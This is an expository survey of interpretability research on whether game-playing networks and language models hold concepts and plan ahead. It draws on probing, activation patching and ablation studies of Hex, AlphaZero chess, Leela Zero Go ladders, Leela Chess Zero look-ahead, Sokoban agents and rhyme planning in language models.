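Patching replaces activations with those from a different input instead of deleting them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports patching experiments on networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same parts, but patching them changed the answer. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much a part of the activations affects the network's answer.

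In a game program, the search can use information in the network only if that information reaches the policy or value output. If the network represents a bridge but the representation affects neither output, it can't influence the program's play, however large the search budget is.

### Positions that require the concept

A behavioural test avoids that problem because it looks only at moves. Such a test is hard to design, since a program may understand a concept and have no reason to use it. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but gives no bonus for winning quickly. Lovering and colleagues found that, in one Hex position that was already won, their program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A test that accepted only the quickest win would wrongly fail this program.

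They therefore constructed positions in which the program loses unless it uses the concept. For the bridge, they put the template somewhere on the board and connected its two pieces to the program's edges, so that completing the bridge would win. They then gave the opponent a chain that needed only the bridge's cells to win, and added random pieces to make the position valid. The opponent plays in one of the two cells, and the program passes the test if it plays in the other.

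Passing still doesn't prove that the program has the concept. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all their positions of this kind could be described as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", although the program's results differed somewhat between concepts. A search can also pass without the concept of a bridge, because trying a wrong reply and then the opponent's next move leads to a finished game, which the rules score as a loss. Running the test both with the search and with the network's top move alone is therefore useful.

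### What came first in Hex

Lovering and colleagues applied both tests to the strongest of Jones's Hex programs for the 9×9 board. Its network has 8 layers of 512 neurons, and its search examines 64 positions per move. They tested 21 checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, to see when each ability appeared.

They chose nine concepts that human players learn. Seven help the player who has them:

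- the bridge, and three larger templates (crescent, trapezoid and span) that also connect pieces inside the board;
- the edge template, which guarantees a connection from a piece to a side of the board;
- two patterns from ladders, in which one player keeps pushing along an edge and the other keeps blocking. In a bottleneck the blocker holds out, and in an escape a piece further along lets the attacker through.

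The other two concern moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. The program passed these tests if it left those cells empty as it continued playing against itself.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the concept's pieces were scattered. For the behavioural tests, they used 100 boards per concept, and they repeated both kinds of test with three random seeds.

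Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they kept the true labels and scrambled the boards, moving the contents of each cell to another cell in the same way on every board. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. Scrambling makes no difference to a linear probe on the raw board, because the probe can rearrange its weights to match. If a probe on a later layer does better with the original boards, the difference must come from how the network processes them. But the difference may not be due entirely to knowledge of the concept. The network may also process scrambled boards poorly because they look unlike anything in its training.

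By the end of training, the probes could read most of the concepts selectively, and the program could use all seven helpful ones to win. It did less well with the other two, still making pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests. Such moves rarely stop it from winning, so training does little to discourage them. The probes worked best on the final layers for concepts that were enough to win at once, and on the middle layers for concepts that were only useful later.

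With search, the program began to pass more of the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and the policy output alone improved later. Lovering and colleagues then compared the first checkpoints at which behaviour and probing accuracy had each improved by 5% over their baselines. Behaviour usually improved first, though both levelled off near the end of training. The ladder patterns were an exception, because probes detected them easily but with low selectivity. This may be because ladders run along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

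Lovering and colleagues conclude that MCTS discovers the concepts first and the network learns them afterwards, as training pulls the policy output towards the visit counts. That is plausible, but they did not change the network's representation of a concept and observe the effect on its play. They say they haven't shown that failing to recognise a concept on a board leads the network to fail to use it there.

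### Other explanations of the order

The order may partly result from how the tests measured each ability. A probe that guesses between "bridge" and "no bridge" is right half the time, whereas a player who guesses among dozens of empty cells rarely finds the only good reply, so a 5% improvement over the baseline means different things on the two tests. The behavioural tests also used positions close to the end of the game, while the probes did not always do so.

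The network may also have had the concept earlier in a form the probes missed. Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on one layer at a time and never probed the policy or value output. These probes could have missed a concept that was spread over several layers or that only a nonlinear calculation could recover.

The rules, the search code and the budget of 64 positions are the same at every checkpoint. If the program with search fails the bridge test early in training and passes it later, the weights must have changed in a way that helps the search. So "MCTS discovers concepts first" can't mean that MCTS discovers them without the network's help.

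The network can help by evaluating a later position correctly, as in the two-move example. A Hex network, for instance, might learn to recognise that a nearly finished chain is dangerous before it learns to recognise a bridge. A search could then look a move or two ahead, find the danger and choose the right reply, even though a probe for bridges in the original position would find nothing.

There is some evidence for such a stage. Before the program could pass the tests, the correct move's score had already begun to stand out from the others. Lovering and colleagues call this "pre-conceptual" information. They wondered whether the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, but found that it learned this only about halfway through training, after behaviour had begun to improve.

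I would be cautious, then, about describing a concept as "only in the search" at those middle checkpoints.

The evidence is consistent with the weights and the search together being able to produce the concept before the network could represent it in a single forward pass. Deleting or patching the relevant activations at each checkpoint would be a better test than comparing dates.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

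At about the same time, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for a much larger set of concepts in the original AlphaZero's chess network. Their results show how much human chess knowledge a network can acquire without training on human games, but not whether the search was ahead of the network, because the study left out the search.

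The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 others that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe for every layer and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw board, on a network with random weights, and on random labels. A probe's improvement from layer to layer can be read as an increase in V-information for an observer who can use only linear functions.

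For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, it typically climbed over the first ten of the twenty layers and then levelled off. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games by different checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of what pieces are worth and the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one. His assessment is a loose behavioural test, and it is consistent with the probe results.

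McGrath and colleagues stress that probes show correlation, not causation. For example, their probes could read Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer before the policy and value outputs branch off. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing when the researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a handful of Stockfish concepts. The network apparently computed something related to imbalance but made little direct use of it.

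*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline across the layers of a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy in detecting concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in the early layers to 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. Someone who probed only the early layers could easily overestimate how much the network's choice of move depends on human concepts.

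### Finding concepts without names

A probe can find only concepts that the researcher has thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero's search tree to look for concepts that human players may not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, first released in 2023). They were interested in ideas that motivate a plan, and a plan becomes visible only over several moves.

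In one of the positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, whereas with the pawn still on h7 White would be losing.

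To find such ideas, Schut and colleagues ran MCTS from a position and took the line of play that it preferred, along with a line that it had rated worse. They passed the positions in both lines through the network and recorded the activations of one layer. They then looked for a direction $v$ that separates the lines:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every depth } t.$$

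Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is those $t$ moves into the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours directions that involve few activations. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off later, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction.

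Many directions satisfy conditions like these, so they filtered the results. They first checked whether an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint could learn each concept. The checkpoint had to choose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept, a requirement that eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the checkpoint to copy the final network's policy on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because their directions were not consistently easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

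Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After a first set, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
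| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because only four people took part. They also say the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study had no group that saw the puzzles but not AlphaZero's lines, so we can't separate that effect from learning the concepts.

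The method doesn't show whether these concepts belong to the network or to the search. The directions are in the network's activations, but the search chose the positions on which the researchers measured them. A concept may appear only when the network processes positions several moves into the line, as the −0.9 did in the two-move example. The student experiment does show that part of the skill fits into weights, because the student learned to choose more of the right moves in a single forward pass.

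### Ladders in Go

The difference between searching and recognising is especially clear in a Go tactic called the ladder. A player captures a group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a group to one liberty. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, the attacker fills one of them, and the pattern repeats in a staircase across the board. When the staircase reaches the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

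The first move can therefore be good or bad depending on a single stone far away. A ladder that crosses ten lines of the board takes about 40 moves, counting both players. A person can trace the diagonal by eye. MCTS adds only one position per simulation, so it needs at least 40 simulations to reach the end, and more if it also explores other moves. Many Go programs, from the original AlphaGo onwards, have relied on separate code to work out ladders.

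Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero (distinct from Leela Chess Zero), has no such code. In 2023, Haoxing Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker, and ran Leela Zero's network on them without the search. The policy output gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network can therefore distinguish these cases in a single forward pass.

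Du then used patching to find where the network makes the distinction. The network has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels, which are grids of activations that cover the board. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some activations with those from the matching board with a breaker. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the effect that a real breaker has on the logarithm of the move's probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the network's output depends on the information in that channel.

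Channel 118 seems to register whether a stone stands in the relevant path, which takes much less computation than playing the ladder out. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel therefore does not detect ladders as such, and some other part of the network has to detect that a ladder is under way.

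This shortcut has limits. Information can travel only about two points per block in each direction, so a signal that forms in the first five blocks can't reflect a stone on the far side of the board. Du also found that the network judged ladders less accurately when their starting lengths were shorter or longer than the two tested, probably because players rarely play out long ladders in real games. The network uses separate channels for ladders in other directions. Leela Zero's network arguably knows how a nearby breaker affects a simple ladder, but not how to read ladders in general. Strong Go programs also misjudge some large circular groups, which suggests that they too rely on rules of thumb that usually work.

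### Combining the two tests

The table applies when both tests concern the same concept and similar positions, and the whole program takes the behavioural test with a stated search budget. "Yes" for the probe means the probe is accurate and selective.

| Probe succeeds? | Program passes with search? | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network represents the concept and the program can use it, as with bridges in Hex at the end of training. The program's play may still not depend on what the probe reads. | Delete or patch the information and repeat the behavioural test. |
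| Yes | No | The information doesn't affect the outputs enough, or the probe reads something that merely tends to accompany the concept. | Check that the test leaves no other way to win, then patch the information and see whether the outputs change. |
| No | Yes | The search works out the answer with the network's help, or the network has the concept in a form that the probe misses. Both are possible for Hex midway through training. | Repeat the behavioural test with a budget of one position. A pass shows that the network can find the answer alone, and a failure suggests that it needs the search. |
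| No | No | Neither test has found the concept at this budget. | Try a larger budget, other layers and other positions before concluding that the program lacks it. |

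## Looking for look-ahead inside the network

A chess program limited to examining one position can't do a tree search, but its network may still look ahead. The Leela Chess Zero network processes a position through 15 layers in turn, and some of those layers may have learned to work out future moves. The network was trained to reproduce the results of searches, and computing a few moves ahead is one way to do that. If the network learned to do this, switching off the programmed tree search leaves the learned search running.

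*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question with a puzzle. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. Leela's network finds the knight move in one forward pass. It might look ahead, computing something about the later positions, such as what a rook on h4 would attack, and using the result to choose the present move. Or it might have stored a pattern that favours the knight sacrifice when the king is in the corner, the queen covers its escape square and a rook can reach the edge of the board. If the network looks ahead, its weights hold a procedure for producing answers like this one, whereas a stored pattern would be closer to the answer itself.

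### What would tell the two apart

Look-ahead and a stored pattern can both find the right move, so finding it doesn't show which one the network uses. Showing that the network uses information about h4 isn't enough either, because the stored pattern also needs that information. The sacrifice fails if Black can guard h4 or block the rook's check, and a network trained on enough of these failures could have learned the exceptions one at a time.

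Reuse is better evidence, because a look-ahead procedure applies the same parts to many kinds of position and so should also work on combinations of pieces that never occurred together in training. Some of the network's activations should also represent a later move before the network produces its present one, and changing those activations should change the present move to match. Extra computation should improve the network's play, as it improves an outer search. Finding the steps of the procedure in the weights would be the most direct evidence.

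There is no sharp boundary between a stored pattern and a more general rule. A rule might cover only a knight sacrifice on g6, the same sacrifice on either side of the board, or every checkmate by a rook along the edge. As rules cover more cases, it eventually becomes odd to call them stored patterns. It is more useful to ask how many different cases the same parts of the network handle.

### Activation patching and ablation

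Researchers use activation patching to look for look-ahead. They take activations from a "corrupted" board, which differs slightly from the original and has a different best move, and insert them into the forward pass on the original board. If this makes the right move less probable, the patched component carried information that differed between the two boards and that the choice depended on. Du used this method to locate ladder breakers in Leela Zero.

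Jenner and colleagues measure the effect by the fall in the log odds of the right move,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives it. A fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%.

The result depends heavily on the corrupted board. If it differs from the original in a crude way, such as an extra pawn that attacks the knight's destination square, simple rules will respond to the difference too. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered the best move's probability below 10% in Leela's network but hardly affected the output of a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. Patching then isolates information that affects the strong network's choice of move but has little effect on the weak one's.

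Ablation removes a component instead of replacing its contents. In a transformer such as Leela's network, the natural components to remove are attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information the receiving square takes from the sending one. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, and Leela's network has 360 heads. A researcher can set a whole head's output to zero or cut a single connection between two squares. As with amnesic probing, the researcher then needs to compare the effect with a baseline, such as the effect of cutting other connections in the same head.

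### Future moves in Leela's activations

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela's network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

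They number both players' moves in one sequence, so the third move is the solver's next move after the opponent's reply. In the example, it is the rook's move to h4. Their first experiment patched one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, which are bound to matter. That reduction averaged only 0.55.

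The second experiment cut connections between squares in the network's heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". Cutting that one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. They also found 78 heads whose connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they cut the connections leading out of its destination in the rook heads, so that the network could still register the move but not what the rook would do next. Such cuts reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, while cutting connections in the heads for other pieces had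 little effect.

For the third, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. For each square $y$ it computes the score

$$h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations on the first move's destination, $h_y$ is the list on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are tables of numbers that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the prediction. (A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from.) After layer 12, the prediction was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, was right 15% of the time. A blind guess among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the layout of the pieces gives something away, but most of the 92% comes from what the network has computed.

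The three results support one another. The probe alone could be reading information the network never uses, and patching alone would not show that the information concerns a move. The piece-movement heads are the best evidence of a procedure, because the same heads work across different squares and puzzles. Still, Jenner and colleagues did not find the complete algorithm, and they don't explain why the opponent's reply seems to matter so little.

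One could object that Jenner and colleagues chose the positions to favour their result, since they kept only 2.5% of the puzzles, and puzzles are already unusual positions. They excluded puzzles the network failed because nobody knows which line it might have been following, and puzzles a weak network solved because those probably don't require look-ahead. This selection need not undermine their claim, which is only that the network looks ahead in some positions. But we can't tell from their figures how much of the network's ordinary play depends on look-ahead.

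The selection also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. In the remaining selected puzzles the effects were generally much weaker, and for L12H12 cutting the other 4,095 connections did more harm than cutting the one from the third move, which reverses the overall result. At least part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices, which would put it nearer to the stored-pattern end of the range than the averages suggest.

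### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network and reported look-ahead of up to seven moves. This counts both players' moves, so the seventh is the solver's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a noticeable effect in most of the puzzle types tested. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but still above that of a probe on a random network, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near the seventh move.

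Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences between the groups. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head has much effect. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in longer lines that don't.

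This looks like a collection of specialised mechanisms, but some of them recur along the line. L12H12 appears to respond to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether the three moves are the first to third, the third to fifth or the fifth to seventh. We would expect this regularity if training had produced a few general steps that the network can apply at different distances, each tied to a certain kind of exchange, whereas memorising whole combinations would not require it. Cruz nonetheless says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

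Looking ahead also doesn't amount to searching, which involves comparing several continuations. A network could follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, use a general rule to pick a safe move. Jenner and colleagues studied only positions with one clearly best line, so they use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search".

To find out whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so the network uses information about later moves in both lines. But it may not compare them. The probabilities must add up to one, so if patching weakens the case for one of two favoured moves, the other gains even if the network evaluated each line separately. An outer search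 also uses what it has found to decide which line to examine next, and these experiments do not show the network doing that. Sandmann and colleagues found that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the same network, so a line that the network represents does not always determine its move.

### A Sokoban agent without a planner

The evidence is more complete for a smaller network that plays a simpler game, Sokoban. The player walks around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. A good player has to work out the route of each box before starting to push.

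Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game on 8 × 8 grids with four boxes and four targets. Its design comes from earlier work by Arthur Guez and colleagues. The agent learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. Its network has three layers, which it runs three times for each step in the game, and it carries its activations over from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick.

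The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them guide what it does. To look for such sequences, they probed for two concepts at each square of the grid. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after it had finished the level.

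Linear probes given only the 32 activations for one square predicted both concepts much better than probes on the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions from the activations usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. In others, the agent reassigned a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, though the evidence comes from individual examples.

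To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, the researchers changed them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate turn at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, this happened in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. In the first layer, the success rate for pushing was 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random directions.

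These interventions do more than force the next step, because the agent has to carry out the rest of the altered plan to solve the level. But the researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so the results don't show that intervening only at the start would redirect the agent for the whole level.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions came closer to what the agent later did, and the extra time helped it solve more of the harder levels. This benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the probed concepts, which suggests that the agent uses those concepts to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that its plan predicted actions about 50 steps ahead.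 They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it has to commit itself, and that training rewards this.

The case for planning was weaker in Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues found little sign of the walking concept that had worked in Sokoban. A version covering only the next 16 steps did better, but its scores were still fairly low, and it was unclear whether the agent represented the directions of its moves or only the squares it would visit. They suggest that the agent plans as far as some nearby goal, such as a pill that lets it eat ghosts, so a concept defined by a fixed number of steps would match its plans only roughly. These results are preliminary and rest on probes, so they don't show that the representations control the agent's moves.

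### How the weights extend a plan

The probes show that the agent has a plan, but not how its weights produce one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) explains much of the mechanism in an agent of the same design.

The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each a grid covering the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that 59, which they named path channels, record future movements. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, which lets the agent keep two plans that cross the same square at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced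 it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds its plans with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One set of kernels starts short path segments next to boxes and targets. Another set extends them, so if "right" is active at a square, the kernel activates "right" at the next square along. Some of these extending kernels work forward from boxes, others work backward from targets, and weaker ones turn a corner.

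Suppose a box has to go right along a corridor through squares 1 to 6 to reach a target on square 7, and that each pass extends each segment by one square. (The real kernels are less regular.) The first pass marks squares 1 and 6, and the second marks 2 and 5. The third marks 3 and 4, which joins the two segments, so the agent has a complete route before it pushes anything.

If a wall is in the way, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels pass that value back along the segment and erase the last few moves, which leaves room for another route. When two routes compete for a box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights responsible for this suppression to zero, and both stayed active.

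Here the weights clearly hold a procedure, a set of rules for starting, extending, erasing and choosing between routes. The route for a particular level exists only in the activations, while the agent works on that level. The extension kernels also encode part of how the game works, namely where a box ends up after a push, although nobody supplied that information. In Cummins's terms, the network executes the rules in its kernels and represents the route they produce.

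The account predicts that the agent could solve larger boards if longer paths remained stable, which would not be expected from a store of memorised routes. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately. The description is still partial, because they could not label 21 channels. They also warn that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the agent's move through the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% through a probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% through the channels and 20.7% through a probe.

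### What a fixed number of layers allows

One might object that a chess network can't really search in a forward pass because the pass has a fixed length. Leela's network uses 15 layers on every position, however difficult, while an outer search can continue for as long as its budget allows. The Sokoban agent doesn't have this limit, because it keeps its activations between steps and can go on improving a plan while it stands still or walks in circles.

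A network with a fixed number of layers could still run a procedure, but only for a limited number of steps. Bush and colleagues applied their method to a second Sokoban agent, whose network has 24 blocks of layers and carries nothing over between time steps. Its plans seemed to improve from block to block. The probes for box movements became more accurate until about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own movements until about the sixteenth, as if the network planned the boxes' movements first and then the agent's. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan was complete by the tenth block. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a network can spread the steps of a plan over its layers.

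When such a network fails on a long line, its weights may lack the procedure, or they may have it and run out of layers. Success on short lines doesn't show which explanation is right, because stored patterns would also be most reliable there. The fall in a Leela network's success from mates in one to mates in five therefore fits both explanations. The Sokoban experiment on the 40 × 40 board is more informative because the researchers changed how well the procedure could run without changing the procedure itself.

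For the same reason, a network limited to one position still does some computation. If it finds the knight sacrifice by look-ahead, then before the forward pass it has only what Audi called a disposition to believe that the rook will give mate on h4. Its activations come to represent the rook's move partway through the layers. That particular fact can't be found in the weights, even though the network needs no tree search to use it.

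### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may select a later word in advance. Rhyme is a convenient test because the end of a line has to match the end of an earlier one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally produced a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations associated with "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model had selected the rhyme early and chosen those words to lead to it.

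Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this involves no backward planning, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital happens to be. Being able to read the later word from the activations is not enough to satisfy either condition. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

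Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model usually got this right. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening the corresponding representations in cases where the models had failed made "an" more likely. In rhyming couplets, changing the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme of the second in the larger models, but the new wording led up to the new rhyme no better than the old wording did. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of both kinds of planning in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion weights. The two studies measure backward planning differently, and Hanna and Ameisen also saw the intermediate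 words change but did not find that the change helped.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where in the text models encode a coming rhyme and whether they use the information there. They tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line had begun. Ma and Rui then patched in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme, in 63% of its completions at the most effective layer. In the other models, patching the line break had almost no effect, but patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all but the smallest. Those models apparently retrieve the rhyme from that word when it is needed.

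Ma and Rui traced the exception to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Patching along this path alone reproduced 90% of the effect, although the estimate is rough because it rests on five pairs of prompts. The heads may carry only the sound that the next line has to match, not a word the model has chosen. That would be less of a plan than the "rabbit" in Claude. The result also leaves open whether Gemma adapts the middle of the line to the rhyme.

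A model that finds a rhyme only at the end of the line needs only stored associations between words that sound alike. Preparing for the rhyme earlier in the line requires something more like a procedure, since the preparation differs from line to line. Hanna and Ameisen think that models acquire such procedures piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. The mechanism that chooses "an" before "accountant" differs from the one that handles couplets, so evidence that a model plans in one task doesn't show that it plans in another.

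## Judging a system whose parts give different answers

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In one chess puzzle, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver mate on the next move. Partway through Leela's network, the activations strongly favour this capture. The final policy output gives it only 5.8% and favours moving the queen back to c8, which loses. An observer would conclude from the middle layers that the network had found the mate, but from its play that it had missed it.

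### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues found such cases with the logit lens, a technique first used on language models. It shows what a network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running set of activations, and after the last layer a final component, the policy head, turns the activations into move probabilities. To read layer 6, for example, researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling that the activations normally go through, and pass the result to the policy head.

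Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself. But it applies the policy head to the outputs of earlier layers, while in normal operation the head receives only the output of the last layer.

To check that the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues entered each layer's policy in a tournament. Counting layers from 0 to 14, the policy from layer 10 was rated 1,082, layer 12's 1,356, layer 13's 1,670, and the complete network 2,268. The later layers reorder the moves rather than merely becoming more confident in an early choice. A layer's ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers.

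### Forgotten puzzles

In many puzzles, the network had the right move at some middle layer but the wrong one at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected positions with the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to find look-ahead, and also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

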